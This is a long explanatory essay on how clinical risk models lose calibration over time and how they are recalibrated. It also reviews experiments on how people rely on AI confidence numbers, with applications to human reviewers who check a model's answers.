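EuroSCORE, which dates from 1999, estimates the chance that a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) summarises its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths, which should be 1, fell from 0.73 to 0.37. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

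Predicted and actual risk moved apart because patients became older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, while care improved. Surgeons may also have taken on riskier patients because they expected better results. Multiplying every predicted risk by 0.73 would have made the predictions right on average in 2001, but by 2011 it would have lowered the predicted risk only from 7.6% to 5.6%, twice the actual death rate.

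Hickey and colleagues refitted EuroSCORE's formula to the same decade of operations in several ways. The intercept, the constant that raises or lowers every patient's predicted risk, fell steadily. The weights of some risk factors, such as the urgency of the operation, stayed fairly stable, but others changed. Changing the intercept alone could therefore correct a good part of the drift.

EuroSCORE II replaced the original after some 13 years (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021, *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*). It has had a similar problem in the Netherlands. In *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, the Cardiothoracic Surgery Registration Committee of the Netherlands Heart Registration (2023) checked it in three-month periods on 103,404 operations from 2013 to 2019. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths ranged from 0.50 to 0.95, and the AUROC from 0.82 to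 0.89. The overprediction may not all be drift, since EuroSCORE II could have overpredicted deaths in Dutch hospitals from the start.

### Kidney injury

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, compared how quickly different types of model lose calibration. They built seven models to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, using admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003. They then tested the models on admissions from each of the next nine years. The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but all seven models came to overestimate the risk. The overestimate grew over the years for the regression models but stayed small and stable for the neural network and the random forest, which averages many decision trees.

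Over the same period, the share of patients who developed a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If only the base rate had changed, the prior correction would have multiplied the odds by 0.79, turning a risk of 20% into 16.5%. Davis and colleagues found that the falling rate was strongly linked to the growing overestimates. But the links between risk factors and injury also changed, and this coincided with the differences between types of model.

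*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis from the same project, adds models that predict death within 30 days of admission. Among these, logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights, the standard method for training a probe, drifted about as little as the random forest. This is mildly encouraging for probes, but only as long as the language model stays the same.

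Drift can also mislead people who use a risk model to compare groups of hospitals rather than to assess individual patients. *Maintaining a National Acute Kidney Injury Risk Prediction Model* (Davis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) studied a model that the veterans' hospitals use to compare their 18 regions. It predicts kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart. Over 90,295 procedures, there were 75% as many injuries as the model predicted, so most regions seemed to be doing better than expected. With an updated model, 16 regions did about as well as expected and two were doing increasingly badly.

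The study tried two ways of updating the model. Retraining it every year, five times in all, brought the ratio to 0.94. Monitoring it and changing it only when its calibration got worse took one retraining and two recalibrations, and brought the ratio to 1.01.

### How much of the model to change

The smallest update to a model changes only the intercept. The next smallest changes the intercept and the slope, as in Platt scaling. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* (Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues, 2017) calls both of these recalibration. It distinguishes them from revision, which re-estimates the individual weights, and extension, which also adds new predictors. For a probe on 4,096 activation values, recalibration fits one or two numbers, revision fits 4,097, and extension fits more.

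A larger update can correct more kinds of error but needs more data. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, offer a rule for choosing. It starts by fitting every version to the new patients, then makes up to three comparisons:

1. If a full refit doesn't fit the new outcomes significantly better than the original model, keep the original.
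2. Otherwise, compare the refit with a version that has only a new intercept. If the refit isn't significantly better, use the new intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare the refit with a version that has a new intercept and slope. Use the refit only if it is significantly better.

Each test allows for the number of extra weights in the refit, since extra weights always improve the fit a little by chance. The procedure therefore selects the smallest change whose fit isn't significantly worse than that of a full refit.

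In one example from Vergouwe and colleagues, a test that compared the refitted model only with the original favoured the refitted model. But that model's calibration slope, the slope that Platt scaling would fit to new outcomes, was 0.86. It should be 1, and a lower value means that the predictions are too extreme. Closed testing selected a new intercept instead, and the resulting model wasn't overfitted.

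### Updating a lung transplant model

The United States uses predicted one-year survival to help decide who receives donor lungs. Between 2005 and 2015 it updated the scoring system only twice. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, examined what more frequent updates would have done. They fitted a logistic regression to 2,853 transplants from 2007 to 2009; 17.8% of these patients died within a year. They then updated the model every one, two, four or eight quarters from 2010 to 2015, each time using only the patients since the last update, and tested it on the patients who came next. Those 24 quarters had 10,948 patients and a death rate of 13.2%. Each cell in the table gives the Brier score, then the calibration slope.

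| Strategy | Every quarter | Every 2 quarters | Every 4 quarters | Every 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 / 0.79 | 0.118 / 0.79 | 0.118 / 0.79 | 0.118 / 0.79 |
| New intercept | 0.113 / 0.76 | 0.113 / 0.78 | 0.114 / 0.76 | 0.114 / 0.76 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.113 / 0.77 | 0.113 / 0.84 | 0.114 / 0.81 | 0.114 / 0.80 |
| Full refit | 0.118 / 0.02 | 0.114 / 0.18 | 0.114 / 0.50 | 0.114 / 0.57 |
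| Closed testing | 0.116 / 0.12 | 0.114 / 0.75 | 0.114 / 0.72 | 0.114 / 0.58 |

Recalibration did best, and a quarterly refit was no better than leaving the model unchanged. The refit had to estimate 15 coefficients from about 60 deaths a quarter. One coefficient was for patients with a large rise in creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, and seven of the 24 quarters had no such patients.

Closed testing didn't solve this problem. In 12 of the 24 quarters it kept the current model, probably in some cases because 60 deaths were too few to reveal the drift. In five others it selected the full refit, even though there was too little data to support one.

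The Brier scores also show how weak the model was. Giving every patient the average risk of 13.2%, which nobody knew in advance, would have scored 0.115. The original model did worse, and the best updates only slightly better. Their AUROC was only about 0.60.

Adding older data to each quarterly update greatly improved the refitted model. With seven earlier quarters included, its Brier score fell to 0.113 and its calibration slope rose to 0.76. For recalibration, older data hardly changed the Brier score, but it improved the calibration slope from 0.77 to 0.92 when both intercept and slope were updated. Schnellinger and colleagues' conclusion that the amount of old data hardly matters for recalibration overlooks this improvement.

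All these results are too favourable because the researchers updated the model with the one-year outcomes of patients from the quarter that had just ended. A real transplant programme would have had to wait another year for those outcomes.

### A COVID-19 model that updates itself

In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022), Levy, Coppa and colleagues built the delay into their test. Their model predicts whether a patient admitted with COVID-19 will be alive after 28 days. They trained it on 7,346 patients from the first weeks of the pandemic at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, and tested it on 25,677 later patients.

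Without updates, the AUROC was 0.758, close to the 0.772 on early patients from a hospital left out of training. The integrated calibration index, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and a smooth curve through the observed outcomes, was 0.119. It resembles an ECE without bins. Survival had risen from 77% among the early patients to 89% among the later ones, and this 12-point rise is about the size of the calibration error.

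The updating system uses a window of the latest 2,000 patients whose 28 days have passed, and the window advances 500 patients at a time. Whenever the index exceeds 0.03, the system fits a new intercept and slope. This lowered the overall index from 0.119 to 0.016, with an AUROC of 0.755. Changing only the intercept gave an index of 0.021. Re-estimating all the weights gave 0.014, but the AUROC fell to 0.749. This was workable because each window included about 220 deaths on average and the model had only a few predictors.

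The updates also mattered for decisions. Levy and colleagues calculated each model's net benefit, which weighs correctly flagged patients against false alarms. Over a wide range of thresholds, using the original model would have been worse than treating everyone or treating no one, whichever was better. The updated model was generally useful. However, they used old records, so no doctor had acted on the updated predictions.

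### How a correction goes wrong

Frequent updates leave little data for each one. In the transplant data, the death rate varied between quarters with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. With about 456 patients a quarter, chance alone would produce about 1.6 points. Fitting a new intercept every quarter therefore partly fits random variation. The quarterly updates were still worthwhile because the death rate had fallen by more than four points since the original model. If the rate had stayed the same, they would mostly have added noise.

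A correction becomes less accurate the longer it goes without an update. Schnellinger and colleagues also used the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic, which adds up calibration errors across groups of patients with similar predicted risks. The statistic was 18.5 when they updated the intercept and slope every quarter, 59.2 when they did so every eight quarters, and 290.5 when they made no updates.

A correction is also partly out of date from the start. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if an outcome becomes steadily more common over five years, a model fitted to the whole period is calibrated to its midpoint, so it is already two and a half years behind when doctors start to use it. This could be why annual retraining of the catheterisation model still left some overestimation, although the study doesn't test that explanation.

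A correction that works overall may help some groups more than others. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed models that predicted death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery across ten years of surgical cases at the veterans' hospitals. A drift detector triggered two recalibrations of the death model, six of the readmission model and four of the pneumonia model. These kept overall calibration stable or restored it. But the original pneumonia model had lost calibration only for men, and the updates improved calibration more for men, who made up 91% of the cases. In later years, the calibration gap between men and women was wider than it would have been without updates. The wider gap doesn't mean the updates harmed women, but a check of overall calibration could not have shown whether they did.

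### Four systems in daily use

Hospitals have also begun to monitor AI systems after installing them. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) tracked four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. Each sequence in the table gives the values before deployment, in the first six months of use and after that.

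| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Usual wait for outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden decline on wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| Risk estimated from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7–30 days |

Calibration got worse early in all four systems. AUROC also fell, especially for the scans, so rankings don't always stay stable as they did for EuroSCORE and the kidney models.

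The decline in the slope correlated with missing inputs, such as laboratory results that hadn't arrived when the system made its prediction, and much more weakly with changes in patients' demographics. This is only a correlation in four systems, but missing inputs are a useful warning because a hospital can count them without waiting for outcomes. It can count alarms just as early. Davis, Dorn and colleagues mention a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the pandemic, after which it went out of use for a time. Neither signal would have revealed the insurance company's new policy terms in January.

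### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

If a model leads doctors to treat high-risk patients and the treatment works, the model will seem to have overestimated the risk. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues call this a particularly difficult problem, because nobody observes what would have happened without the treatment.

Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of dying without extra treatment, and the model correctly predicts 40%. The hospital gives extra treatment to everyone above 30%, which halves their risk, so 20 die. Recalibrating the model on these outcomes lowers its prediction for such patients to 20%, which matches the observed death rate but is below the treatment threshold. The next 100 patients like them therefore get no extra treatment, and 40 die instead of 20.

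Researchers simulated such feedback with intensive-care data. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), models in use may impair their own later performance and that of other models. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports that a model predicting death lost 9 to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, when researchers retrained it once after use and set the threshold to still catch 90% of deaths. Another model predicting death, built after a kidney injury model was already in use, lost 8 to 15%. In a real hospital, the size of the effect depends on how often staff act on the forecasts and how well the treatment works.

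The insurance reviewer can avoid this problem by grading the model's original answer rather than the corrected one, since checking an answer doesn't change whether the model got it right. Agents are closer to the hospital case. If an overseer stops a payment, its consequences never appear, and someone has to judge from the documents whether the payment would have been correct.

### Outcomes that nobody checks

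Sometimes a forecast affects whether anyone learns the outcome. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues give the example of a doctor who suggests a biopsy when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%. If the model overestimates the risk, the doctor will do many unnecessary biopsies, and the results will show the error. But if it underestimates the risk, some patients with cancer will score below 10% and not get a biopsy, so their cancers will be missing from the data for recalibrating the model.

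The insurance reviewer has the same blind spot for high scores. Suppose the 700 answers that the reviewer passes each day have a confidence of 0.95, and the 300 that the reviewer checks have a confidence of 0.60. After a change, these are the true results:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | In the reviewer's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 700 | 560 | 80% | No |
| 0.60 | 300 | 180 | 60% | Yes |

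In the records, 60% of the answers scored at 0.60 are right, which is perfect calibration. A recalibration fitted to these records would therefore leave the 0.95 unchanged.

Customer complaints don't fill the gap. Suppose customers dispute 28 of the 140 wrong answers and 7 of the 560 right ones. Only 20% of the 35 disputed answers are right, so a recalibration fitted to them would change a confidence of 0.95 to 0.20, when the correct figure is 0.80. More complaints of the same kind wouldn't help, because customers would still dispute wrong answers more often than right ones.

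The remedy is to check a random sample of the passed answers. Suppose the reviewer checks a random 50 of the 700 passed answers each day, and a random 250 of the 300 low-scoring ones. On an average day, 40 of the 50 passed answers will be right. If the true share were still 95%, a sample with 40 or fewer right answers would occur about once in 6,000 days, so one day's sample is enough to signal a problem. After five days, the estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

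If someone uses these checks to fit one correction for all scores, each passed answer needs a weight of 14 (700/50) and each low-scoring one a weight of 1.2 (300/250). Otherwise the low-scoring answers have far too much influence. Software should also draw the sample, because a reviewer who picks answers that look suspicious will bring the bias back.

To check 50 random passed answers a day, the reviewer stops opening 50 low-scoring answers that contain about 20 errors. The 50 passed answers contain only two or three errors in normal times, so the reviewer catches about 17 fewer errors a day. When accuracy has dropped to 80%, they contain about ten. With ten random checks a day instead of 50, the reviewer catches three or four fewer errors on a normal day, but reaching the same precision takes five weeks instead of one.

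## Experiments with people who see the confidence number

A correct probability helps people make decisions. Suppose salting a road costs $1,000 and leaving it unsalted costs $6,000 if it freezes. Salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of ice is above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. A road manager can therefore decide from a stated 30% chance of freezing, but not from a forecast low of 1 °C.

*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports three experiments in which people decided whether to salt roads. Participants who saw probabilities made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a temperature. When the forecasts became less accurate, participants who saw only a temperature grew reluctant to act, and seeing probabilities reduced this effect.

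Those experiments compared giving people a probability with giving them none. An overseer of a language model also needs to know whether people use the number well when they must weigh it against their own judgement, and whether they notice when it is wrong.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. The accuracy of the final decisions may not reveal either. If an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, a person who accepts all its advice gets 80 right answers. Another person who corrects ten of the 20 wrong answers but replaces ten right answers with wrong ones also gets 80.

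*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively. About half used a stricter pair of measures, which require people to answer before they see the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start don't count, because they can't show whether the person can tell good advice from bad.

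Seeing a confidence number can help people better judge when to trust a model without making their decisions more accurate. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Some saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. These workers trusted the model more when its confidence was high, but seeing the number didn't make their final predictions more accurate.

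Zhang and colleagues suggest that people also need knowledge that the model lacks. If the model and the person would each be right in 60% of the model's low-confidence cases, overruling the model gains nothing. The insurance reviewer has an advantage because they can open the policy document. The experiment was also small, so it could have missed a modest gain.

### Learning to correct a number

With enough experience, people may learn how far to trust a badly scaled confidence number. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this on 200 people over 50 rounds each. In every round, the participant watched coloured dots for one second, then saw which colour an AI judged more numerous and how confident it was. The participant said whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The dot counts were equal, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right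 half the time.

Each participant saw one of four kinds of confidence. The table gives the typical confidence for right and wrong answers, then the participants' accuracy in the first and last ten rounds.

| AI confidence | When right | When wrong | Accuracy, first ten | Accuracy, last ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
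| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% at the end. Participants had much more trouble with the reversed signal. In that group, 44% got 60% or less right in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which each person carries out a kind of Platt scaling in their head. If the AI reports confidence $c$, the person's own estimate $v$ that it is right follows

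$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c},$$

where $b$ is the person's general trust in the AI and $w$ is their sensitivity to its confidence. The outcome $g$ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. After each round, the person adjusts both numbers in proportion to the surprise, $g - v$:

$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g-v), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g-v)\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

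The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ vary between people and depend on whether the AI was right. At participants' average starting values, $b = 0.60$ and $w = 0.69$, a person treats a reported 90% as 89%. If the AI then reports 90% and is wrong, $b$ falls to 0.19 and $w$ to 0.59 at the average learning rates for the overconfident group, which are 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity. The person now treats a reported 90% as 82%.

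The model matched 75% of the participants' decisions. In the model, people who failed with the reversed signal adjusted their sensitivity much less after a wrong answer than those who succeeded (a learning rate of 0.015, compared with 0.50). The $w$ of those who failed ended near zero, so they had stopped using the confidence number but hadn't learned to reverse it.

The task was easier than an overseer's. The confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998 when calculated from the published settings. Even the standard confidence wasn't calibrated, since an answer reported at 60% was right about 96% of the time. Participants mainly had to find a cut-off, and few probes separate right from wrong answers so cleanly.

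They also saw about 25 errors in 50 rounds. If 5% of the answers that a reviewer passes are wrong, the reviewer would have to learn the outcomes of about 500 passed answers to see 25 errors. Li and Steyvers note that late or missing feedback would probably make learning harder.

The signal's calibration also never changed during the experiment, so participants never had to readjust. By the end, those with the overconfident AI had a $b$ of −1.9 and a $w$ of about 2.8. If a developer then recalibrated the display so that 60% meant 60%, these people would, under the model, take it as 32%. They would presumably adjust again, but a developer who corrects a number that people have long used should at least tell them about the change.

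### Calibration and what people do

Recalibration may make little difference to people's actions when the original error is moderate. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed rain forecasts to 150 people, who rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people saw estimates of whether borrowers would repay and rated how likely they were to approve the loans. Isotonic regression cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but decisions followed the calibrated forecasts about as closely as the uncalibrated ones. Participants saw only 20 forecasts each, so they could hardly have noticed the difference.

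Nizri and colleagues also tried adjusting the calibrated forecasts for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, people treat a probability $p$ as if it were

$$\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.71$, a value fitted to US respondents, 90% feels like 79% and 10% feels like 17%. The display therefore has to show a more extreme number for people to perceive the true one. Showing 97% would make a true 90% feel like 90%, but the approximate formula from Nizri and colleagues would show 99.8%.

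In both tasks, people's decisions followed the adjusted forecasts significantly more closely than the calibrated ones, while their ratings of trust stayed about the same. The study doesn't report whether this improved the decisions. A reviewer who sees 99.8% confidence on answers that are wrong one time in ten doesn't have the information needed to decide how many to check.

### The dispute over distorted confidence

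*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) makes the best-known case for distorting the confidence that people see. Participants judged paintings, city photographs, sarcastic comments and people's incomes, first alone and then with advice. The advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants, and it was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074. People changed their responses only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted a model of this behaviour and used it to find a more confident display that should lead to better final answers.

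The researchers then showed new participants either the original or the exaggerated confidence. The exaggerated version improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a further test in the UK, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The likely reason is that the advice on paintings was about 90% accurate, while people in the earlier US sample were 64% accurate on their own, so almost anything that makes people follow such advice more often will help them.

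The main weakness of the argument is that exaggeration also makes wrong advice more persuasive, so it can do harm where the person knows better than the AI. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their display can mislead and say the method isn't suitable for practical use. They tested no experts, gave no feedback on individual answers and didn't study how people adapt over time. Li and Steyvers's results suggest that people who get feedback would learn to discount the exaggeration, and the benefit might then disappear.

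Understating confidence is also risky. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that an underconfident AI led people to reject correct advice, so its help improved their accuracy less.

The confidence number may still be useful for teaching. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell was of a type that can indicate cancer. They practised on 100 images with the right answers and another 100 with the predictions of an AI that was 94% accurate. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. A second group saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the predicted cell type. The researchers then tested all three groups without the AI.

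Only the group shown the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. The reliability term of their Brier score, which measures calibration error, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. When a typical participant in this group reported 90% confidence, they were right about 66% of the time before seeing the AI and about 77% afterwards. Accuracy rose by three or four points in every group, so the overcautious display gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Participants who saw it had learned to be less certain in general, but apparently not which cells deserved more doubt. According to the paper, none of this justifies secretly misreporting a model's confidence, and the calibrated probability should remain available.

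When an overseer uses a fixed threshold, distorting the displayed confidence has no advantage over openly changing the threshold. Showing 0.8 as 0.9 lets through the same answers as lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, but the overseer no longer knows how many errors to expect. Distortion is easier to justify when people weigh the number informally, but even then it depends on knowing that they follow the AI too little.

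A confidence number can also be adapted to its user without becoming misleading. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the whole pile. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in the three main groups. In one of them, though, piles with more red cards tended to show the player fewer red cards than other piles with the same AI probability, so a player who took both the cards and the AI at face value would adjust their estimate in the wrong direction.

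When their first guess was poor, players in the groups without this conflict ended on the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often. The proposed remedy is to recalibrate the AI's probability separately for different levels of the player's confidence. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) gives the theory behind it. If the AI's confidence is perfectly aligned with the person's, an optimal decision rule exists under which a rise in either one never lowers the person's trust in a prediction. In the card game, the remedy raised the share of best guesses by only about two percentage points. It also requires people to record their own confidence before they see the AI's, and a reviewer with 300 answers to check may not have time to do that.

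### More detail and other kinds of help

A single number for a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested more detailed displays on 192 people, who each judged eight AI answers to difficult medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. The display showed either no uncertainty information, one figure for the whole answer, a figure for each reasoning step, or shading for each word.

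Shading the words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose about equally for right answers (83% to 89%) and wrong ones (52% to 57%), so people were no better at telling them apart. With a number for each step, people checked less. They searched the web in 25% of cases, compared with 34% without any uncertainty display, and opened fewer of the links in the answers. Their confidence in their own final answers also fell, from 4.25 to 3.96 on a five-point scale.

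No display significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. This may be partly because Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the numbers overconfident, as is typical of current methods. The displays also differed in how they looked and how the software computed the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences in results. The drop in checking is still a concern for anyone designing a display for overseers, because the number is meant to direct their checks.

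Whether a probability helps more than an explanation seems to depend on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 27, 100 and 80 students. In the smallest, seeing the AI's answer to a visual puzzle raised the students' accuracy from 37% to 50%. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

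The study of 100 students used harder puzzles, on which the AI was right six times out of ten. Students who saw its probabilities had the highest accuracy, 60.5%, but the differences between kinds of help could easily be due to chance. The study of 80 students used logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was again right six times out of ten, but the differences between kinds of help were much larger.

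| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The probabilities were of little use on the logic questions, partly because the AI often gave wrong answers very high probabilities. Calibrated probabilities might have been more useful. Even with the AI's explanations, students left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

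Cohen and colleagues also calculated how a simple rule would have done on the visual puzzles. The rule takes the AI's answer when the AI's two highest probabilities are far enough apart, and otherwise keeps the student's answer. The rule would have given 69.5% accuracy, nine points more than the students achieved when they saw the same probabilities and decided for themselves. The calculation reused the students' responses, so the rule needs a fresh test, but the result suggests that applying a fixed rule to the probabilities can give more accurate answers than judging case by case.

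### Expert players and professional overseers

Skilled people may handle AI advice better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI systems. On questions that teams could discuss, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw two systems' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer. Their first answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers 82%. Teams gave up a right answer for a wrong one in only 1.7% of cases and failed to adopt an available right answer in 3.9%.

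The confidence scores contributed little to this success. Teams based only 2.2% of their revisions on them, and those revisions were right 52% of the time. The systems came from different developers and their scores had no common scale, so 93% from one could mean less than 87% from another. Agreement influenced teams more, and sometimes misled them. When one of the systems gave the same wrong answer as the team, the team failed to adopt the other system's right answer 64.5% of the time. An overseer who compares a model's answer with their own first impression could make the same mistake.

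Teams could also stop a system from answering by itself, which is closer to overseeing an agent. Eight of the nine teams gained points by doing so. Together, the teams gained 79% of the points that someone could have gained by knowing in advance what each system would do. They had the advantage of seeing within minutes whether a system's answers were right.

Trivia players are experts at trivia who chose to compete. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments in their review used lay participants. Most of the other experiments described here also used novices, students or online workers, who risked at most a small bonus.

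The arithmetic of thresholds also applies to professionals, because it depends on the answers and not on who reviews them. For professionals too, a doubtful answer is worth checking only if the check brings in better information. Professionals who get quick feedback would probably learn to correct a consistent bias, since novices did so in 50 rounds. It is less certain that detailed displays would have the same effect on how much professionals check. A reviewer whose job is to open the source documents may keep opening them, or may rely on the display instead.

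None of these experiments followed professional overseers through months of routine work in which errors are rare. None replaced the model partway through, used a confidence number from a probe, or gave people feedback on a random sample of the answers they had accepted, as random audits would.
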